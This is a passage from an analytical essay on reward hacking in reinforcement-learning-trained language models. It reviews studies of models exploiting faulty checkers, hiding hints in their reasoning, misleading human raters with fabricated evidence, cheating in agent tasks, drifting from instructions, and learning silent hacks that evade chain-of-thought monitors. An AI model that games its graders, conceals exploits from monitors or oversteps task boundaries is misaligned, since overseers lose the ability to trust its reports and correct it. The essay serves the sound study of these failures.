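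So the model learned the exploit more slowly when it required more work, but it still learned it. The slower learning may not come from a preference for less work. A model that has to calculate the answer from a hint will sometimes make a mistake, and may need more training before it first produces a response that uses the hint. Both would slow learning even in a model with no such preference.

When Wang, Joshi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics without a loophole, its TRACE score fell, meaning it came to depend more on completing its reasoning. With a loophole, the score rose for the same kind of model, algorithm and task.

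### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

The programming prompts told the model to say it was cheating if it used the solution provided. In one example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model copied the solution and gave an ordinary explanation of how to find the next larger number with the same digits. Wang, Joshi and colleagues then replaced the provided solution with one for a different problem. The model's explanation still described how to find the next larger number, but its program did something else.

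On math problems, a model given a hint sometimes presented its switch to the hinted answer as a correction. One model was asked how many carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard. It calculated 2, then concluded without justification that the maximum was 0, the hinted answer. A reader could easily think the model had simply corrected a mistake.

Anthropic researchers reported similar behaviour in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Wang, Joshi and colleagues, the study found that models trained by reinforcement learning can exploit subtle cues in a prompt while their reasoning remains plausible.

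The exploits that took the least work were the hardest to detect by reading the model's reasoning. When models had to calculate the answer from a hint, they tended to write the calculation down, so the 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch them. The monitor was much worse at detecting exploits that used direct hints or the loophole for negative numbers.

### Graders that learn from human judgements

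A reward model can have loopholes that nobody added on purpose. It may reward features that often accompany good answers, such as length or a confident style, even when the answer is wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which Xu discusses, compared a model before and after training on a reward learned from human preferences. Human evaluators' ratings of its performance rose by 9.4 points, while its actual performance fell by 1.8. According to Xu, the trained model's tactics included fabricating evidence, making consistent but fallacious arguments, and writing code that was hard to read but passed superficial checks.

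Xu interprets this as a sudden jump from one style of response to another. Scores from before and after training can't show that the change was sudden, because a gradual change could produce the same two scores. The example also fits the nickname "slacker" poorly, because arguing persuasively for a wrong answer may take more writing than giving a plain answer. Training would favour the persuasive argument because it convinces the grader more often.

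### Exploits in small text-based worlds

Developers of leading models seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to trace an exploit to a particular reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) therefore adapted a set of small grid environments designed for safety research in 2017. In several of them, the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. The prompt gave the model a text picture of the grid and a list of possible actions, but did not state the goal.

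They first tested four existing models without further training. In an environment with a short route through a hazardous area, GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. All four models took the hazardous route whether or not a supervisor was present, so the gap between the scores doesn't show that they noticed when they were unsupervised. In another environment, where the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 13.3 and its hidden score was 3.4.

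The paper's most vivid example is weaker evidence of reward hacking. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a small track and earns reward for stepping on arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells to collect the reward from one tile, but it earned less observed reward than a model that completed laps.

| Model in Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden score |
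|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |

The honest strategy scored higher on both measures, so GPT-5-mini's loop was a poor way even to maximize reward. The last two rows also complicate Çağatan and Zhao's conclusion that missing instructions are not the main cause of the failures. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal raised its hidden score by 31 points, more than half of the gap between it and Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

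A good hidden score can be misleading too. One environment tests whether an agent allows itself to be shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence. The models could already earn some reward with an unsafe strategy, and they settled on it before exploring enough to find a safer one. Larger models, different prompts and entropy regularisation did not solve the problem. This explanation does not require the models to prefer easy work.

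### Cheating rates in current models

Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The table combines figures from the tracker with others reported by InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article about the results.

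| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread in cheating rates shows that capable models don't inevitably cheat often. Even within one company, rates vary widely, with Google's three models ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. Chance could explain small differences, such as the one between 0.8% and 1.1%, unless Gray Swan ran each scenario a great many times.

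A low cheating rate can still produce alarming headlines. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs, so whether a model has ever cheated depends heavily on how many times someone tests it.

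Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than satisfying a faulty checker. It includes crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is harmful but different from pretending to have solved a problem.

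Any such rate also depends on how cheating is detected. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its cheating figures cover what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. Its staff confirmed the reported cases by hand, but the tool could have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on human or model judges by planting loopholes whose use a program can detect. This makes the count more reliable for those loopholes, but a model may exploit others that the program doesn't look for.

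How often a model cheats, even when measured accurately, doesn't show which rewards it received in training. A model might rarely cheat because its graders were strict, or because its developers later trained it not to. A model might cheat often because its graders were weak, but the models in the gridworld study found bad strategies before any training on those environments. Separating these causes requires a comparison like OpenAI's, in which the same model is trained on the same kinds of tasks with different graders.

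The situation during a test can also change how often models cheat, without any change in training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models, telling agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the shared record of other agents' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while 94% did after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The effect carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

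## Instructions and readability that the reward ignores

A user might ask for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5 and request the answer in French. A proof in English that ends in the right number still earns full reward if it is graded only against an answer key. This is the other behaviour that Xu describes as clever slacking, and it arises because the reward ignores whether the model followed the instruction. Xu argues that a model that ignores the request is maximising the only objective it has, rather than being disobedient.

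### Mathematics problems with instructions attached

Xu's main evidence comes from *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers attached one to three instructions to each of 420 problems, which ranged from grade-school exercises to AIME. The instructions included avoiding commas, using exactly three bullet points, staying under a word limit, writing in a given language and ending with a set phrase. A program checked whether each response complied.

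Hard and soft accuracy measure how well responses follow instructions, regardless of whether the answer is right. Hard accuracy is the share of responses that follow every instruction, and soft accuracy is the average share of instructions each response follows. A response that follows two of three instructions scores 0 on hard accuracy and 0.67 on soft accuracy.

Fu and colleagues trained four base models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Separately, they trained the same models to imitate 18,000 correct solutions by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. In the table, "full compliance" means hard accuracy.

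| Base model | Full compliance before training | After imitation | After GRPO | Mathematics accuracy before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% | 7.86% | 9.52% | 1.21% | 14.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% | 7.86% | 10.48% | 13.59% | 28.39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% | 7.86% | 8.33% | 18.91% | 24.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% | 8.09% | 7.85% | 20.68% | 32.61% |

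The accuracy figures are averages over five ordinary mathematics benchmarks, not the 420 problems with instructions, so the table doesn't show that the same responses became more correct and less compliant.

Only Qwen2.5-7B had a large drop in compliance after GRPO. The number of prompts it fully complied with fell from 67 to 44, and its soft accuracy fell from 33.1% to 27.3%. The other models fully complied with 2, 4 and 8 fewer prompts, which could be chance. Their scores may also have had little room to fall. Imitation left all four models near 8%, and responses might reach that level by accident, since a response can avoid a forbidden word or stay under a word limit even if the model ignores the instruction.

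### Indifference, length or lost skill

Xu attributes the decline in compliance during training to a reward that didn't depend on whether the model followed instructions. But this explanation applies only if the training prompts contained instructions, and Fu and colleagues describe theirs simply as mathematics problems. If those problems contained no instructions, the model was never rewarded for ignoring one, and the decline was a side effect of learning something else.

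Imitation is also hard to fit into this explanation, because it involved no reward yet reduced Qwen2.5-7B's compliance more than GRPO did. When Fu and colleagues applied GRPO after imitation, compliance barely changed, from 7.86% to 7.62%. Xu reproduces the results for GRPO alone but leaves out those for imitation.

Fu and colleagues found that responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than responses that were only one or the other. They argue from this that models often sacrifice either correctness or compliance, but the same pattern can occur without any trade-off. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B followed every instruction on 22% of prompts and answered 36% correctly. If correctness and compliance were unrelated, 8% of responses would achieve both, 28% would only be correct and 14% would only comply.

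Adding instructions made 21 of 23 existing models less accurate, which is better evidence of a trade-off between following instructions and answering correctly. If following instructions makes correct answers less likely, and the training prompts include instructions, then a reward that scores only the final answer favours ignoring them.

Longer responses could reduce compliance even if the model is just as good at following instructions. Suppose a model told to avoid commas slips in 1% of its sentences. A 20-sentence response would comply 82% of the time, but a 200-sentence response only 13%. Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning also puts more text between the instruction and the answer.

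Compliance with instructions fell as reasoning grew longer, but harder problems also need longer reasoning, so difficulty could have explained the drop. To test length directly, researchers added the word "Wait" whenever a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about to stop reasoning. Soft accuracy on grade-school problems fell steadily as the same model reasoned for longer.

They then trained that model with an answer-only reward and different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, full compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, while mathematics accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000, compliance fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%. The changes in compliance were only 8 and 12 prompts. Neither run rewarded compliance, so the missing reward can't explain why compliance rose in one and fell in the other.

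Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning to bring them closer to the answer. Qwen3-32B's full compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so it could follow some of the instructions it had been missing, but its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. They ran this test on three other models, not on the Qwen2.5-7B model whose compliance had fallen most, so they can't rule out that this model had lost some of its skill at following instructions. The sharp fall in compliance after imitating long solutions suggests that length contributed.

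Instruction following does not have to decline as reasoning improves. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores at several stages of training on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 46.6%, while an intermediate model trained on a few thousand conversational examples scored 71.7%. Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning then raised the intermediate model's AIME accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0% and left its IF-Eval score almost unchanged, at 72.0%. After further training that included general instructions and human preferences, the final model scored 83.3% on IF-Eval and 79.8% on AIME, higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on both.

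### Instructions that models neglect despite a reward

Rewarding every instruction only partly solves the problem, which suggests that instructions suffer for reasons beyond being left out of the reward. In *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with up to five instructions, giving one point for each instruction followed. The model improved reliably on instructions that it already followed often. Its gains on harder ones varied widely, and it hardly improved on some that it had almost never followed.

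One of the two reasons Zhang and colleagues give is that the model seldom follows hard instructions, so training has few successful responses to reinforce.

An easy instruction also earns as many points as a hard one. A response that follows all five instructions still earns the most, because ignoring a hard one always loses a point. But easy instructions dominate early training because they account for more of the differences in reward within a group. An instruction that the model follows half the time contributes 0.25 to the variance of the reward, compared with about 0.01 for one that it follows 1% of the time.

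Zhang and colleagues collected 900 successful responses to types of instruction that the model followed less than half the time, and trained the model to imitate them before starting reinforcement learning. They tested the trained model on IFBench, which uses types of instruction that were not in the training data.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | IFBench prompts with every instruction followed |
|---|---|
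| None | 18.5% |
| One point per instruction | 35.1% |
| Imitation first, then one point per instruction | 39.2% |
| Imitation first, then more reward for rarely followed instructions | 44.3% |

The second row supports Xu's view that rewards matter, since rewarding instructions nearly doubled compliance. The third row shows that some of the remaining neglect had another cause, because imitation improved compliance without any change to the reward. In one category of training instructions, success stayed at 0% under every method. That category included a request to copy the words between two character positions, which may have been too difficult for the model.

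### Reasoning in two languages

Checking answers against a key also doesn't measure whether people can read the reasoning. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It suspected the cause was the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. For DeepSeek-R1, it first trained the model on conversational examples, then added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This reward slightly lowered the model's performance.

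That tradeoff suggests mixing languages may have helped the model. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of this in successive versions of a model called Tina-Open-RS1. Language mixing increased during reinforcement learning, and among responses to the same prompt, those that mixed languages were correct more often. GRPO therefore made mixing more common, just as it spread Chinese reasoning in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues.

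Li and colleagues also studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese versions of MATH500 problems but in only 0.6% of its responses to English versions. Some switches saved tokens. For example, the English word "undefined" takes one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two. When the researchers blocked English words in responses to the Chinese problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, though they acknowledge that the blocking itself may have caused some of the drop.

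The same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam. Mixing therefore seems to be a habit that helps on some problems but persists even where it hurts.

Tests by Li and colleagues also complicate DeepSeek's account. On Chinese problems, DeepSeek-R1 switched languages in 27.1% of responses and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 10.9%, even though only DeepSeek-R1 had received the language reward. The researchers suggest that the discrepancy may come from their method, which always selected the model's most probable token.

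The final answer is usually less affected than the reasoning. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages in their reasoning, especially on harder tasks, but tend to answer in the user's language. Instructions about the reasoning itself have little effect. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about language, format and length, and even the best open model tested followed them in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces.

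### Solutions that are hard to check

Reasoning in a single language can be hard to follow too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this before DeepSeek-R1 appeared, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, they became largely unintelligible but still reached the correct answer.

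Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably. These solutions were also longer, which could account for some of the difficulty given the short time limit.

In another version of the training, Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded the model for solutions that a much smaller model judged correct. They kept training this judge on honest and deliberately misleading solutions. After training, people could check the model's honest solutions as easily as before, but the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness.

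Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". If clear and unclear solutions were equally likely to be correct, writing clearly should not have reduced accuracy. But the same network also had to learn to write the misleading solutions, which may have made it less accurate.

More recent work suggests that stronger models can be harder to follow. Roytburg and Sridhar (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models incomplete reasoning from 12 reasoning models to test whether they could finish the tasks. Across 84,000 traces, reasoning from the highest-performing and most efficient models was the least useful. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show that answer-only reward caused the difference. Efficient reasoning may also leave out steps that a weaker model needs.

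Some examples are much stranger than missing steps. A comment on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's o3 model writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that the text is an efficient code, since it repeats a word, and suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a human.

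### Exploitation or drift

"Exploits" is too strong a word for most of these cases, because it suggests that a model gains something by leaving out what its developers wanted. Responses that mixed languages did earn more reward on average, but they did so by solving more problems. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance fell even further when it was trained by imitation, which uses no reward.

Drift is a better description when a trait doesn't affect the reward, and habit and chance decide which of the equally rewarded responses spread. Undirected changes are more likely to damage a skill than to improve it, just as random edits to a proof seldom make it clearer. Drift is therefore consistent with compliance falling in all four of Fu and colleagues' models after GRPO, rather than rising in some and falling in others. For the same reason, a model that starts out writing readable text could become less readable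 even if unreadable text never earned a higher reward.

Li and colleagues' comparison offers a way to tell whether compliance falls because the reward favours ignoring instructions or because of drift. Researchers could add instructions to the training prompts and check whether responses that ignore them receive higher rewards than responses that follow them. If they do, the reward favours ignoring instructions. If the rewards are the same and compliance still falls, drift is the more likely cause.

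## Adding the missing terms to the reward

When a reward ignores whether a model's steps are valid or whether it uses the language the user asked for, developers can try adding the missing terms. Proposition 3.2 in *The Policy Cliff* gives a formal argument for doing so. Suppose two actions tie for best in some state and the designer prefers one of them. Xu proves that, for any ε > 0, some change to the reward function makes the preferred action strictly better without altering any reward by more than ε.

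The proof reuses the construction behind the instability result, but here the designer chooses which action becomes optimal. Xu raises the preferred action's optimal Q-value by ε / (1 + discount factor), then derives a reward that produces the new value. With ε at 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, this puts the preferred action ahead by about 0.0005.

In Xu's example, a model could answer a question equally well in free text or in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. A small bonus for JSON makes it the only optimal format, and Xu expects the model's behaviour to "snap" to it. A program can easily recognise JSON, but to use the same method on reasoning, developers need something that can recognise a sound derivation. The proposition guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but not that anyone can compute it.

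### How large the bonus has to be

A tiny bonus for sound responses is enough only if the policy is exactly optimal and has no KL penalty. With a KL penalty of weight β, the bonus multiplies the ratio of sound to slack responses by exp(bonus / β). Suppose slack correct responses outnumber sound ones by 3 to 1, and the developers want 99 sound responses for every slack one. The ratio has to grow by a factor of 297, so the bonus must be β × log 297, which is about 0.23 when β is 0.04 and 0.006 when β is 0.001.

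The bonus for sound reasoning has to be even larger when a shortcut succeeds more often. If sound reasoning succeeds 80% of the time and a shortcut 90%, the bonus has to exceed 0.1 before sound reasoning earns more on average. For the exploit that passed a faulty checker 95% of the time, when honest work passed 40%, the bonus would have to exceed 0.55. The optimal Q-values may still be equal in both cases, but training responds to how often the current model succeeds.

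The scorer's mistakes also matter. Suppose it gives the bonus to a share t of soundly reasoned responses and a share u of unsound ones. Sound reasoning earns more when

bonus × (t − u) > b − a

The judge that Mang and colleagues tested accepted 83% of sound solutions (t) and 3% of flawed ones (u), so t − u was 0.8. In the example with success rates of 80% and 90%, the bonus would then have to exceed 0.125 instead of 0.1. But if training taught the model to write flawed solutions that the judge accepted 73% of the time, the bonus would have to exceed 1, and if u reached t, no bonus would be large enough.

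### Rewarding a requested length

A program can count tokens without error, which makes length one of the easiest terms to add. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), whose work Xu cites, put a target length in each prompt in *L1* and trained a model on

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

where correctness is 1 or 0. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a 50-token shortcut loses 0.285 and a 1,000-token proof loses nothing. The proof then earns more on average even if the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time and the proof 80%. If the target is 50 tokens, the proof loses 0.285 instead.

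The user's request therefore decides which length the reward favours, whereas an ordinary length penalty always favours the shorter response. This gives users control over how much the model writes, but it doesn't reward the model for writing valid steps. A shortcut followed by 950 tokens of filler meets a target of 1,000 as well as the proof does. When two responses have the same length, t equals u, and the term has no effect on soundness.

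### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

Yu and colleagues added two measures of their own, one at a time, to the reward for a correct answer. Causal importance is how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, and sufficiency is whether another model can get the answer from the reasoning alone. To save computing power, they cut the reasoning off at every tenth of its length instead of after every token.

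A weight of 1 worked best for both measures. At that weight, they rose while accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer-only reward. Training on one measure generally improved the other too. The reasoning included more steps specific to the problem and fewer remarks that would fit any puzzle of the same kind.

A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, since the second model could then solve the problem without following any steps. To check for this, Yu and colleagues scored the same responses with a stricter version of the measure, which also deletes paraphrases of the question. The stricter score rose as well, so copying doesn't explain the whole improvement.

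Causal importance has a different weakness. A model that can answer correctly without its full reasoning would still score high if it gave a wrong answer whenever that reasoning was cut short, because its answer would seem to depend on the missing text. Sufficiency rose during the same training, which is some evidence against this, since giving wrong answers in those cases wouldn't make the reasoning any clearer.

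With a weight of 1, a clear solution that ends in a wrong answer can earn as much as a correct answer with no usable reasoning. This could have reduced accuracy, but it did not in these experiments. Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, so the model that mistook a square region for a triangle and still got the right area could have scored well on both. Yu and colleagues also found that the extra rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the original model almost never succeeded, because the rewards contain no information about how to solve them.

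#### A few examples before reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues also improved the reasoning without changing the reward. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended close to zero, including small sudoku puzzles, rotating a matrix and counting the 1s in a binary number. They asked o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to explain solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate these explanations, with the final answers removed, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

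| Explanations imitated first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. On a matrix-transformation task, the model had previously written vague plans. After imitating 64 explanations and then undergoing reinforcement learning, it wrote out the matrix as it applied each operation.

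The reward was the same in every row, so the differences came from the starting model's habits. Even a handful of examples had a visible effect. Besides breaking a tie, the examples probably also showed the model a method that works, which raises a, the success rate of sound reasoning. Once a is well above b, an answer-only reward favours sound reasoning without help, and both measures did keep rising during reinforcement learning.

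This remedy needs a stronger model or a person who can already explain the task, and it brings back the human-style demonstrations that DeepSeek deliberately left out when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The added rewards need only a second model that can follow an explanation.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model is meant to detect invalid steps, which neither of Yu and colleagues' measures does. Jia and colleagues used one when training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on questions about images. The process reward model, which has 7 billion parameters, labeled each step true or false, and the average of those labels was added to the reward for a correct answer. They compared this with two rewards from a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, which either scored each response's reasoning from 0 to 1 or ranked all the correct responses to the same question.

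| Reward | Correct answers | Correct answers consistent with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Answer and average step score | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Answer and judge's score | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Answer and judge's ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The step scorer stopped contradictions between reasoning and answer from becoming much more common, but accuracy hardly rose above the 49.0% measured before training. Jia and colleagues attribute this to policy shift, in which training makes the model's responses less like the ones the scorer learned from, so the scores become less reliable.

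The way they combined the rewards may also have contributed. The step score applied to wrong answers as well as right ones, so a wrong answer with approved steps could earn 1, the same as a right answer with no approved steps. Averaging the step scores also rewards padding. In the 7^100 example, "7^100 is odd" is true and the rule "odd numbers leave 1" is false, so a perfect step scorer gives an average of 0.5. Adding eight trivial truths, such as "5 is a prime number", raises the average to 0.9 without fixing the argument. Using the lowest step score instead would prevent this, but then one mistake by the scorer could give a sound proof a low score.

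Jia and colleagues do not report this kind of padding. DeepSeek's experience with reward hacking is still the clearest warning that step scorers can be gamed at scale. Palandye and colleagues compared steps with a reference solution instead of using a trained scorer, and penalised responses with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. Even so, valid reasoning was rarer when they rewarded only the steps than when they rewarded only the answer.

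A model that had learned to game the step reward, as this result suggests, should have had a higher share of matching steps, but the share fell. On the paper's sample of 45 questions, 64% of steps matched after training on the step reward, compared with 77% after training on answers and 79% before any training. Responses also differed more from the reference length, by an average of 6.5 steps compared with 3.6 after answer-only training. With one training run per reward, it is difficult to say what went wrong.

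Their results also suggest that adding a small extra term can lower accuracy. Rewarding the answer alone gave 53.8% accuracy, but giving the step reward a weight of 10% and the answer 90% gave only 49.3%. Equal weights gave 57.4%. The drop with the 10% weight may have been due to an unlucky run.

### Rubrics and rankings

A judge that reads a whole solution can detect missing arguments as well as false steps. Mang and colleagues trained a model to do this with a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular problem. A miracle step loses credit because the solution leaves out work that the rubric describes. The reward ranges from 0 to 1, so a solution with a correct answer but a gap in its argument can receive partial credit.

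With this reward, miracle steps became 71% less common. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct and properly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The method still depends on the judge and needs a suitable rubric for every training problem. A rubric that follows one standard solution too closely could penalise a valid alternative.

Jia and colleagues' ranking avoids the need to decide exactly how good a solution is. The judge sees all the correct responses to a question together and sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. Each response gets

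(responses ranked below it + half of those tied with it) / (number of other correct responses)

and the software then subtracts the group's average. Suppose there are four correct responses, one clearly the best, two tied in the middle and one the worst. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which become +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Adding the reward of 1 for a correct answer gives 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers still earn 0, so good prose can't make a wrong answer more profitable than a right one.

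These limits also determine how strong a shortcut the ranking can overcome. The following calculation assumes large groups and a judge that always ranks sound solutions above slack ones. If nearly all the correct responses are sound, a slack one earns 0.5 and a sound one earns 1, so slack reasoning has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than twice as often. If nearly all the correct responses are slack, a slack one earns 1 and a sound one earns 1.5, so slack reasoning needs to succeed only more than 1.5 times as often. In both cases, the ranking would overcome a shortcut that succeeds 90% of the time against 80% for sound reasoning, but not an exploit that succeeds 95% of the time against 40%.

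Ranking the responses also gave more stable rewards than scoring them separately. Jia and colleagues repeated the judging four times on eight responses to each of 500 questions. The average variance of the reward was 0.026 when the judge scored responses separately and 0.016 when it ranked them. Ranking also takes one call to the judge per question instead of one per response. Four formulas for turning ranks into rewards gave similar results, with between 53.2% and 54.7% of answers correct and consistent.

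It is less certain that comparison itself explains the advantage over separate scores, because the ranking applied only to correct responses, while the separate scores also rewarded well-written wrong ones. A fairer test would give separate scores only to correct responses. The judge also couldn't see the images, so it could rank arguments by their logic but not tell whether a model had misread a graph.

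If every correct response in a group is slack, the ranking can at best favour the least bad one. It can't reward a proof the model never writes, which is a reason to show the model a few good examples first.

### Checking proofs as a whole

Another approach is to set tasks that ask for the reasoning itself. If the task is to prove that 7^100 leaves a remainder of 1, answering only "1" earns no reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained one model to grade complete proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and used those grades to reward a model that wrote proofs.

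A grader trained only to give the right grade could do so while listing faults that didn't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the faults the grader listed were real. The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess its own work. It received more reward when its assessment was accurate, so reporting a gap could score higher than claiming that a flawed proof was complete.

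As the proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek labeled new ones by grading them repeatedly, then trained the grader on those labels. This addresses the policy shift that Jia and colleagues blame for their step scorer's poor results. But the grader is still a neural network, and a flawed proof can earn full reward if the grader tends to miss its kind of error. In the formula for the bonus, better grading raises t − u but doesn't guarantee that it stays high during training.

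Lean, a programming language for mathematics, offers a stricter check. A person or a model writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel rejects an invalid proof, however convincing it looks, so u is close to zero for formal proofs of a fixed statement.

The software around the kernel still needs care. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof and declare new axioms, which it accepts without proof. Both are useful for work in progress, but a grader that ignored Lean's warnings about them would have a loophole as serious as any in a test suite.

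#### What a valid formal proof leaves open

Even if the proof checker is perfect, the formal statement may not mean what its writer intended. Suppose someone translates "find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5" as "there is a number r such that 7^100 leaves the remainder r". A model can prove this by letting r stand for whatever the remainder is, without finding it. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the statement is true.

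Other mistranslations are harder to notice. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, the result can't fall below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A statement that relies on ordinary subtraction may become false, or much easier to prove. Contradictory assumptions are worse, since any conclusion follows from them. If a model writes its own formal statements and earns reward for proving them, it has an incentive to produce easy or empty ones. A human or a model must then act as judge again, checking the statement against the original question.

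A valid proof can also be useless to a reader. With a single command to do the arithmetic, Lean can verify that 7^100 leaves a remainder of 1, but that proof gives a student no more insight than the bare answer "1". If the designer wanted an explanation, the reward is still underspecified, because the one-line proof and an instructive one both pass.

### Penalties that hide the shortcut

Developers who see a model mention a shortcut in its reasoning may be tempted to penalise the mention. Suppose honest work passes a checker 40% of the time, an exploit passes 95% of the time, and the developers subtract 0.7 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions the exploit.

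| Response | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Exploit, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Exploit, not mentioned | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the model mentions the exploit nearly nine times in ten, exploiting now earns about 0.33 on average, less than honest work, so the penalty may seem to work at first. But exploiting without mentioning it still earns the most, so training can make silent exploits more common. As in Proposition 3.2, the extra term breaks a tie, but here the tie is between mentioning the exploit and keeping quiet about it.

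Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. The reward in this run had put pressure on the written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

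Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If hacks rose by 26%, as suspicious features did, silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. Most hacks were still visible in the reasoning, but a monitor that relied on it would have gone from missing about one in nine hacks to missing more than one in three.

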